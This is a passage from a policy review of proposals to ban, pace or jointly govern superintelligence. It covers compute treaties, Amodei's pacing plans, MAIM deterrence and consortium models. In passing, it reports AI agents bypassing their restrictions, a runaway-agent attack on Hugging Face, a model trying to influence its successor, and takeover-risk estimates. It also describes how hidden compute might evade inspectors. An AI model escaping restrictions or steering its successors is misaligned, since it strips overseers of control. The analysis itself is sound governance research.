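A determined government might hide chips from inspectors. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China by 2025, and it would be hard to account for all of them. A secret cluster of 1,000 H100s could exceed the treaty's training limit in 12 days.

Breaking the limit would not be enough to build superintelligence. If a dangerous model took 10^26 FLOP, the same cluster would need about three years to train it. A cluster of 10,000 chips would need only four months, but intelligence services could probably find it. A secret project would also need engineers and electricity, and everyone involved would have to keep quiet. The treaty would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, and people who feared superintelligence would have a strong reason to report the project. Hidden projects are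 therefore a manageable danger as long as superintelligence requires enormous compute.

Better algorithms could remove that protection. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no approval, would produce a model as good as one that takes 10^24 FLOP today. A more recent estimate suggests that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, which would shorten the time to two years. A single discovery can also reduce the compute needed suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer cut it by a factor of about seven.

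The treaty restricts research as well as chips because, if governments limited only compute, they would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. But research is much harder to police than data centres. A few people with ordinary equipment could work on a new approach to AI, and Scher and colleagues admit that intelligence services might miss them. They are also unsure whether their treaty would survive if other approaches to AI, which may need far less compute, began to succeed. A ban would probably delay superintelligence by years, perhaps many, but it seems unlikely to last for ever without becoming much more intrusive.

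### Freedom and lost benefits

Even the original version would give governments new powers to track researchers' jobs, monitor chip sales and punish people for publishing certain ideas. An authoritarian government could easily turn these powers against its critics. American courts might also object. Since 1946, federal law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional. It nearly had the chance in 1979, when the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb but then dropped the case.

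Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous to freedom, because superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants, restrict exports and keep some inventions secret. Their argument is fair if superintelligence is coming soon, but if it is a long way off, people would live under the new surveillance for decades to avoid a concentration of power that might not have happened. Strict limits on what inspectors may collect and public reports on how governments use their powers would reduce this harm.

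A ban would also give up some of the benefits of AI. The AI Policy Institute summarises sceptics as arguing that AI is already speeding up drug discovery and widening access to medical and legal expertise, and that premature rules would give China an advantage. A treaty that bound China equally would largely answer the concern about China. The loss of new medicines is more serious, and it grows with every year of delay because people who are ill now cannot wait for later treatments.

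Supporters of a ban reply that people can have most of the benefits without superintelligence. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who signed the Statement, calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary" and would rather see controllable tools that help people today. The MIRI treaty would allow such tools and the continued use of existing models. But many recent advances have come from general models, and nobody knows how far specialised models could advance without them. The limits could also hinder safety. A company that found a serious fault in an existing model could retrain it only slightly, and would need an exemption to train a safer replacement of the same size.

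### Deciding what to ban

The word "superintelligence" is too vague for a criminal law, and even opponents of the technology define it differently. The Statement describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the accompanying press release says "most". Sanders and Casar would ban any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That definition is closer to AGI than to superintelligence, and a prosecutor might argue that some present systems already meet it. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) explicitly calls for stopping both AGI and superintelligence.

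Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system against this definition, so their proposed treaty instead limits training compute, measured in FLOP. Any unauthorised training above the limit would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. A court could apply this rule easily, but it would forbid many harmless models and might permit a dangerous one that a small team had trained efficiently.

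Deciding where to set the limit is harder because AI's abilities are uneven. A system could become extremely good at hacking or AI research while remaining worse than people at other tasks, and a ban that applied only to machines better than humans at everything would not cover it. To prevent superintelligence, a law would have to set the limit well below that level, which would also stop some systems that people could have used safely.

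## Proposals to slow development and prepare institutions

A ban strict enough to prevent superintelligence would also stop many systems that people could use safely. Pacing is a milder option in which governments or companies limit the speed of AI development without ending it. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, describes pacing as controlling when developers in one country or every country reach a specified level of capability.

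Slowing AI development helps only if people use the extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. Studying their alignment was therefore like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the timing of a slowdown matters as much as its length, because researchers can learn more from more advanced models.

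### Ways to limit the speed

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed an early scheme in which a developer whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities would stop certain research and tell its competitors, who would stop related work too. The developers would resume once they had adequate safety precautions in place.

Any such scheme needs a measurable threshold. OpenAI's safety framework has a "Critical" level for AI that improves itself, but *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* criticises it as too permissive and impossible to measure. The essay proposes that developers halt when AI can complete tasks that take a skilled person two months, with a 50% success rate, and that an independent body judge when this has happened. This rule is clearer, but nobody can apply it yet. METR, whose measurements the essay uses, said in May 2026 that measurements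 above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks, and two months of work is about twenty times as long.

The AI Futures Project suggests four rules that the US government could introduce in roughly this order, choosing either the second or the third.

| Rule | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their compute to serve outside customers | They can stockpile data for later training |
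| Shares of compute | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Slows early progress more than late progress |
| Older models only | AI may assist AI research only if it finished training nine months earlier | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk limit | No company may run more than a 1% existential risk per month | Depends on the assessors' judgement |

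Under the second rule, a regulator could not easily tell whether a company was using its safety quota of compute for safety, because much research improves both safety and capability. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the results and most of the code. A company that used this compute to make its models more capable would then bear the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. But too much openness could make the research less useful, because companies would keep their best models and methods out of it. For this reason, the group would start with a quota of about 5% and raise it if the arrangement worked.

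A rule that makes developers wait before using a new model to build the next one limits the feedback loop more directly. Ord showed that capability cannot reach infinity in finite time if each round of improvement takes some minimum time, and a compulsory wait sets such a minimum. Even if training took no time, a 60-day wait would allow at most six generations a year, and a 90-day wait at most four. Progress could still accelerate if each generation brought a larger gain than the last, or if researchers found better ways to use older models. But people would have two or three months to examine each model before developers used it to build the next.

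In theory, a risk limit is better than any of these rules because it slows companies only when their work is dangerous. It would reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design, or for withdrawing a model that had tried to influence its successor. In an example from the AI Futures Project, development at full speed takes a year and a half to get from AI that automates all coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. The chance that AI irreversibly takes over is 75%. Regulation lowers it to about 40%, which the group converts into a monthly risk of roughly 1% for each of three companies.

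This conversion depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts. Three companies that each run a 1% risk every month have a combined risk of about 42% after 18 months and about 60% after 30. A regulator that stretched the period to 30 months would have to cut each company's monthly limit to a little under 0.6% to keep the total at 40%. The AI Futures Project admits that even 1% is enormously high. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Nobody can measure the risk from AI nearly that precisely, so a company and its assessors could disagree by a factor of ten without either being clearly wrong.

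### Amodei's proposals and the replies

In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Because the request was for the means to slow down later, people could sign the letter without agreeing that a slowdown should begin immediately.

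Amodei went further in September. He was worried that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack would have been far more dangerous with greater abilities. He proposed three steps:

1. AI companies give independent evaluators lasting access to their systems, similar to an employee's. Banks already have supervisors who work in their offices.
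2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei said that parts of the second step would need government support for legal reasons, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

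Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first worry, because a company could still use its best private model to build the next one, and outsiders would know less about that model. A rule that only older models may assist AI research would have the opposite effect, because the public could have a model before it was used for that research.

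Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Some members of Congress thought it too weak. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) quotes Representative Ro Khanna, who wanted a ban on self-improving AI and criminal penalties for developers. Representative Ted Lieu asked whether Amodei would certify that Anthropic could switch off its models and agents, "now and in the future". The question matters because evaluators who find a problem can do little about it if nobody can stop the system.

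Amodei published a more detailed proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on 30 November. He wants a law that requires risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and wider pacing of the most advanced AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) adds that the government could block models it found unsafe, and that companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. Under the speed limit, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop more advanced ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei still opposes a full pause because he thinks it is infeasible, fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, and believes that it can be built safely.

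In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports most of these measures but doubts that they would be binding in practice. He does not see how to specify a risk report that a reluctant company could not game. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. The question is useful because it separates the worry about rivals, which a treaty might remove, from the belief that AI can be built safely, which would be a reason to continue even with a treaty.

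### Pledges, pauses and laws

Companies can easily reverse voluntary safety commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links its safety precautions to the abilities of its models. It dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and no longer promised to stop when a competitor was close behind. The change fits the race model, in which a company has the most to lose from caution when a competitor is close, though that is also when the pledge would have been most valuable.

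Both leading companies nevertheless slowed some of their work later in the year. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another agent bypassed its restrictions, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so by then the pause had either ended or not delayed that model.

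Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. New models that advance the frontier are now subject to a 14-day wait before they can be used for research on their successors, though safety work is exempt. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* reports that Anthropic is also moving staff to safety and security, and that another 100 will follow.

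These are real sacrifices in a race where, by Amodei's account, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but they are modest. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period he wants Congress to impose, and Anthropic released two flagship models in the same month as his essay. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a report by the Bulgarian news site Actualno, says that OpenAI and Anthropic both kept releasing advanced models after September, explaining that they meant to slow the work, not stop it. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

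The most substantial change may be that outsiders now have access. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access similar to an employee's at Anthropic since mid-October. Mowshowitz thinks this falls short of the original promise, partly because companies want to protect their trade secrets. Secrecy also hampered METR's earlier review of risks at several companies. *total research transparency would be nice* says the companies could redact whatever they chose, so for months only a small group inside METR could discuss all the evidence. Other researchers raised many new considerations once they saw it, so evaluators are a much weaker check when they can't consult anyone else.

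The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Shareholders and journalists can judge the companies against these commitments, but the Accord is not legally binding.

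California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce their main risks, and a code of practice explains how they can comply. None of these laws limits how fast AI may improve, and their reporting rules have the gaps that Chan and colleagues identified. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept a different policy for its own decisions, so regulators may be reading the less important document.

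A federal law would avoid a patchwork of state rules, but Amodei wants it to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He also argues that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness. Congress may be more willing to act once Democrats take control in January 2027, although Trump could veto any bill.

### Rivals abroad and at home

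The usual objection to an American slowdown is that China would take the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is about four to eight months ahead. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and methods. Scher and colleagues estimate about six months. By either estimate, the United States could slow down briefly without losing its lead, but it could not wait a decade unless China slowed down too.

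Racing ahead might not preserve the American lead. American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign intelligence service, so China could steal a superhuman model soon after an American company built it. The AI Futures Project argues that the United States might end up further ahead if it slowed its research and urgently improved security. This is plausible if better security takes months, but much less so if it takes many years. Amodei would combine pacing with restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The restrictions would lengthen the time available but could make Beijing less willing to cooperate.

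Strict rules could also backfire. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* warns that leading companies might try to leave the United States, or that unregulated foreign rivals might make them irrelevant. It adds that a limit on training compute could end abruptly, for instance if the law expired or a foreign breakthrough frightened the government into repealing it. Companies would then have more chips and better methods than when the limit began, and might make several years of progress very quickly, so lifting the limit gradually is as important as imposing it.

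At home, critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that suit them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that firms with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out competitors. He also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who would control it. Amodei does have a commercial interest in the rules. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety without sacrificing their commercial advantage, and Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November. A rule that made every company use 70% of its compute to serve customers would reduce research but bring in substantial revenue.

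The best protection against this is to apply demanding rules only to companies at or near the frontier, as Chan and colleagues suggest. A small company making videos would then be exempt, but a rising competitor might still be harmed, since it would face rules that its larger rivals had helped to write. Some rules are also easier for officials to abuse than others. The AI Futures Project notes that a rule setting a fixed share of compute applies equally to everyone, so favouritism would be fairly easy to see, whereas a biased risk assessment could pass for an honest judgement.

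### AI 2040: Plan A

An international agreement would deal with foreign rivals more directly. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) presents a detailed scenario of how one might work, which the group calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, wants development to take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

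hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, sets out the main steps. The United States and China first declare their computing infrastructure and temporarily stop training new models, while existing models continue to run. After long negotiations, training resumes under "total research transparency". Companies at the frontier publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. In America, a "Citizen's Dividend" supports people as unemployment rises.

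Transparency would let inspectors check research more easily, let outside scientists look for dangers, and give companies less reason to pursue a breakthrough that rivals could copy at once. But anyone running a secret project could read the same research, and published algorithms would make each hidden chip more useful. The plan therefore depends on finding nearly all the chips outside the agreement.

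If the agreement collapsed, both countries could use their stockpiled chips, a decade's worth of new hardware, in a sudden race. To address this danger, the AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which each country could destroy the other's AI hardware but would lose its own. This might discourage cheating, much as nuclear deterrence discourages attack. It could also fail in similar ways, through a false alarm or a leader who thought the other side was bluffing.

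The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes the openness but objects that the agreement has no procedures for deciding questions such as when the next model is safe enough to train and what happens if the two governments disagree. The agreement explains in detail how they would watch and deter each other. Without decision procedures, however, either government could hold up progress indefinitely, or leave and claim that the other had been unreasonable.

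The scenario needs leaders to accept by about 2028 that superintelligence is a serious prospect. A reader of the announcement objected that an American government which believed this would probably take over the AI companies. The reader may underestimate how much governments already leave to private contractors, even in making weapons. Still, the scenario's main weakness is probably political. Its technical measures would need years of work, which governments could begin now, but nobody knows how to bring about the necessary agreement between the United States and China.

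### What governments could prepare now

Many useful measures are possible without a treaty or even a decision to slow development. Chan and colleagues group their proposals under three priorities: seeing what AI companies are doing, being able to steer or constrain it, and helping society adapt.

Monitoring AI development more closely would begin with standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast algorithms improve and who approves wider use of new systems inside a company. Independent experts could test models before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants. Monitoring is a sensible place to start because every way of pacing development depends on such information.

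To constrain an intelligence explosion, governments could make further development conditional on adequate monitoring, or limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. They could arrange with data centres to pause particular research jobs without shutting down other work. They could also require companies to run some automated research on networks with no outside connection, so that a system could not escape through them. Chan and colleagues want governments to decide in advance whether and how they would deter another country from rapidly automating its research, and to rehearse such a crisis in war games. They do not rank their many proposals or suggest specific limits, so legislators would still have to make those difficult choices.

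Governments can also influence which technologies arrive first. Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" for speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. A government might fund vaccines and secure software before AI makes biological and cyber attacks much easier. Chan and colleagues suggest tax incentives, prizes, grants of compute and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product if someone develops it. Such measures need no agreement with rivals and do not require anyone to give up a benefit. They are less useful when the same discovery can both protect and harm. For example, a method for finding software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. Ord adds that AI-driven research would by default probably speed up the processes that create risks more than those that reduce them, since safety also depends on slower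 processes such as public deliberation.

MacAskill and Moorhouse, who expect a century of progress in a decade, list challenges well beyond alignment, including new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled dictatorship, a scramble for resources in space, and the treatment of digital minds that may deserve moral consideration. No government could prepare for all of these at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse think some can wait until superintelligent advisers are able to help, but not those that will arrive before the advisers do, or those where the chance to act will have passed by then.

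By this test, safeguards against a coup are urgent, because someone might use the first very capable systems to carry one out. Rules for sharing the gains are also urgent, since people will accept them more easily before they know who will win. The details of property law on distant planets can probably wait. The test is harder to apply to digital minds. Philosophers may understand consciousness much better with AI's help, but by then companies might have created millions of such minds and built businesses that depend on them.

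AI might also help institutions keep up. Chan and colleagues suggest using it in policymaking, with suitable safeguards, and giving courts and legislatures tools to check on the executive. Citizens and civil society would also need timely access to capable systems to detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI by those in power. With such tools, a parliamentary committee with a few dozen staff could examine far more evidence than it can now. But if the same few companies supplied both the committee's tools and the systems it was investigating, a fault or hidden loyalty could affect both. A legislature that wants to rely on AI in a crisis therefore needs to start using it early, while its staff can still check the answers.

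## Proposals about which states or bodies should build it

Limits on the speed of AI development leave open who should eventually build superintelligence. One state or alliance could stay ahead and use its lead to work on safety. Rival states could threaten to sabotage anyone who tries to pull ahead. States could build it together, or private companies with owners around the world could build it.

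| Proposal | Mechanism | Main assumption | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state or alliance leads | The leader spends part of its lead on safety | The lead lasts and the leader is willing to spend it | Rivals steal the technology, or the leader keeps racing |
| Rivals deter one another | Each threatens to sabotage a bid for dominance | Each can detect such a bid and stop it in time | A hidden project, or an attack on a harmless one |
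| States build jointly | Members share control, costs and benefits | Great powers prefer a share to a chance of winning | Deadlock, or a rival bloc builds its own system |
| Companies build with worldwide owners | Investors everywhere profit from success | Governments respect foreigners' shares | Owners collect profits but have no control |

### Could anyone gain a decisive strategic advantage?

All these proposals depend on whether the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, by which Bostrom meant a lead large enough to dominate the world completely. A state can be the strongest power and still fall far short of this. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, yet it did not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of eastern Europe or building its own bomb.

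The lead needed depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China, the middle of the AI Futures Project's estimate, and both countries follow Chan and colleagues' model of accelerating software progress. When China starts, American software is nearly three times as good. Eleven months later it is about fifty times as good, although China is still only six months behind.

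The calculation assumes that China learns nothing from the leader. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, passed details of it to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy. Anyone who stole a model's weights could close most of the gap at once if they had enough chips to run the model.

A fiftyfold lead in software also would not make a state fifty times as powerful. A state that wanted to dominate a nuclear rival by force would first have to disarm it. Rendall and colleagues describe how AI might do this by finding and destroying the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making a missile defence that lets nothing through. Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such attempts, and the attacker would need near-perfect success, since a defence that stopped 99% of 600 warheads would still let six through.

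Nuclear weapons are less useful against a country that outgrows everyone else. If one economy doubled every year while the others grew by 3%, after five years it would be 32 times its original size and the others about a sixth larger. Its rivals would have no obvious moment to threaten war. A decisive advantage therefore seems unlikely within weeks of a breakthrough, but possible over several years if nobody else obtains comparable AI. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unfounded fear of such an advantage might make states quicker to attack in a crisis.

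Bostrom and colleagues suggest that an actor with a decisive advantage could intercept anyone preparing to use the cheap doomsday weapon they worry about. This might be a reason to prefer a path on which one actor has that much power, but the rest of the world would then have to trust that actor, with no means of removing it.

### Keeping a lead and using it for safety

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner expected the American government to take charge of building superintelligence within a few years, much as it had with the atomic bomb. Later that year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote this recommendation as evidence of a growing belief in a race. The Commission's wording covers only acquiring AGI first, whereas Aschenbrenner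 also wanted to use part of the lead to work on safety.

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposed that an "entente", a coalition of democracies, should build advanced AI. The coalition would secure its own chip supply, develop AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Amodei hoped that the coalition would keep growing until its remaining adversaries decided they were better off not competing.

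Parts of this have become American policy. The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) seeks technological dominance through lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres, exports of American AI to allies and tighter controls on what rivals can buy. In November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting AI technology and its supply chains, according to etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026). The declaration covers items that would give an adversary a substantial military or intelligence advantage. The partners include Japan, South Korea, India and Britain, but also Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are not democracies, so the group is not quite the coalition of democracies Amodei proposed. A spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive "small circles".

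Current and former American officials disagree about how secure the US lead is. The Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions on 16 November, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, also thinks the United States is ahead, but says China is close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). Both could be right, because a country can be years behind in chips but only months behind in models.

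A lead helps safety only if the leader is willing to give some of it up. If the United States is eight months ahead and takes six months to repair a serious fault in its best model, it has two months left, and stopping to fix the next fault will be much harder. The leader also doesn't know exactly how far behind its rivals are, so a cautious defence ministry would probably assume the lead is smaller than it is. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which is a reason to keep the lead rather than use it for repairs.

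In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Tegmark raised the more basic objection that the entente strategy amounts to a race to build something nobody knows how to control, so the winner would lose along with everyone else. This is a good objection if control is far off, but if researchers need only another year to achieve it, a coalition with a two-year lead could wait for them. Amodei no longer relies on a lead alone, since his 2026 proposals also include verified agreements with authoritarian governments.

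### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think that a bid for a decisive lead would provoke an attack. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI before he joined Meta. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they describe a form of deterrence that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It works roughly as follows:

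1. One state begins a project that could put it far ahead in AI.
2. Its rivals find out, through spies, satellites or hacked computers.
3. The rivals consider both outcomes intolerable. If the project succeeds, its owner may dominate them, and if its owner loses control, they may die too.
4. They sabotage it, at first secretly, for example by corrupting a training run. If that fails, they attack power stations or cooling systems, and finally the data centres themselves.
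5. The state expects all this, so it does not make the attempt.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that something like this situation already exists, because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. They want governments to make it more stable by explaining in advance how they would respond, by building data centres far from cities, and eventually by letting rivals inspect one another's projects.

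Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on the second step. Spies can count chips and measure electricity use, but a better algorithm may leave no trace outside the laboratory. A government could therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Even if it detects 70% of dangerous projects in time and its sabotage stops 70% of those, it stops only 49% overall. A leader who thought success would bring world domination might accept a 49% risk of being stopped.

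Sabotage may also only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm, probably created by the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. A state whose data centre had failed mysteriously could rebuild it underground, where it would be harder to attack. Its rivals would have to stop every attempt to build superintelligence, since a single success would be enough.

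Escalation is a worse danger. In mutual assured destruction, a government threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack and hopes never to act. Under MAIM, it has to strike a country that has not attacked anyone. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A data centre that trains a dangerous model may also serve hospitals and banks, and a nuclear power might answer an attack on it with missiles. Fear of this might keep rivals from carrying out their threat, and then the threat would not deter anyone.

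AI agents that break their restrictions add to the risk that one government will mistake an accident for an attack. In an article quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how Beijing or Washington could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if runaway agents broke into sensitive infrastructure. If each government already expected sabotage from the other, an accident like the July attack on Hugging Face could look like the start of it.

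It is also unclear which act should trigger an attack. AI takes over AI research gradually, without an event as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion. Claude's share of Anthropic's research has grown steadily, and passing 10% or 20% did not prompt an attack on the company. David Abecassis of MIRI argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence would need much clearer red lines. Governments would have to set them early enough to leave time for a response, when the level of AI would not yet seem to justify a war.

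Defenders of MAIM can reply that deterrence has often worked with vague thresholds. Nobody knew exactly which Soviet move in Berlin would start a war, and the uncertainty encouraged caution. This is a fair point about open moves by a known rival, but it is less convincing for hidden research, where neither side may know how close it is to superintelligence. MAIM is probably better at discouraging a large and openly aggressive project than at preventing superintelligence for long. It might give states more time, but they would still have to decide how to use it.

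### Building together

States could use that time to set up a joint project. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that twelve countries founded in 1954, is a common template. Its members share the costs roughly in proportion to national income, and its scientists publish what they find. A similar laboratory could study AI safety or build open scientific tools without much difficulty. The template suits superintelligence less well, because publishing the weights of a dangerous model would make it available to everyone.

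CERN has also never had to stop others from building particle accelerators. A joint AI project that competed with private companies would add to the race. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis therefore proposed an exclusive version, the *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Exclusivity would end the race and let the consortium take as long as it needed, but it would require the same inspections as a prohibition and give one institution all the power that other plans try to divide.

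In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought look for a model that the United States might accept. They examine Intelsat, the consortium that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. The United States led its founding in 1964 under an interim agreement that left the permanent terms for later. Votes were allocated by investment, and the American member began with about 61% of the shares, which fell as more countries joined. A similar AI consortium could start quickly with a few allies and give its leader a strong position, while still offering other members money and a vote.

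Intelsat is a more realistic model than CERN because it allows for unequal power. But the Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. A rival superintelligence project would be more dangerous than a rival satellite network because the two projects would race each other. An American-led consortium without China would therefore resemble Amodei's entente, with better terms for the allies. If China joined, American leaders would have to share their most valuable technology with the country they fear most.

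OpenAI's leaders suggested a lighter arrangement in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with authority over every project above a certain level of capability or compute. The agency could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they used their models. It would not build anything itself, so companies and countries could keep their own projects.

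The IAEA's record shows how much inspection depends on access. Its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites in the 1980s but learned only after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had a secret weapons programme. States later gave the agency wider powers, but it still cannot punish anyone. It has to refer violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could veto any action against themselves.

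Advanced AI might itself make cooperation easier. Rendall and colleagues mention that it could help monitor arms control agreements, and perhaps let countries make promises they could not later break. However, governments would need to trust the monitoring AI, and they would need the agreement before superintelligence arrived, so this help may come too late to affect the decision about who builds it.

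### Private companies with owners everywhere

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom proposes that private companies develop AGI, selling shares to investors in many countries and operating under rules set by governments. His main argument is that companies, shares and contracts already exist, so this arrangement could be ready much sooner than a new international laboratory.

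Wide ownership might also make the race less dangerous, because a team that owned part of its rival would mind less if the rival won. But shared ownership may not reassure governments as much. China's leaders, for example, might be glad that Chinese pension funds owned shares in an American developer but still be unwilling to accept American control of superintelligence.

Foreign owners would also depend on the host government's goodwill. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. A government that thought superintelligence was vital to its security could similarly freeze foreigners' shares or take over the company. Bostrom's plan needs credible guarantees against this, which are hard to give when the asset may be worth more than everything else in the country.

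Opening investment to everyone would not make ownership equal. The poorer half of humanity owns only about 2% of the world's wealth, so if people bought shares in proportion to their wealth, that half would own about 2% of the company. Governments could correct this by buying shares for everyone, which would be cheapest before anyone knew whether the company would succeed. Half of a company worth $1 trillion, split equally among 8 billion people, would come to about $62 each. If the company's value later rose a hundredfold, each person's share would be worth about $6,200.

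Even then, the owners might have little influence. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta with a much smaller share of its stock. Ordinary shareholders can sue or sell, but these rights depend on courts that a company with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore. Public rules would therefore have to be the main control on developers, and American rules remain weak. Under the voluntary White House Accord, companies have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)).

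### What states have agreed so far

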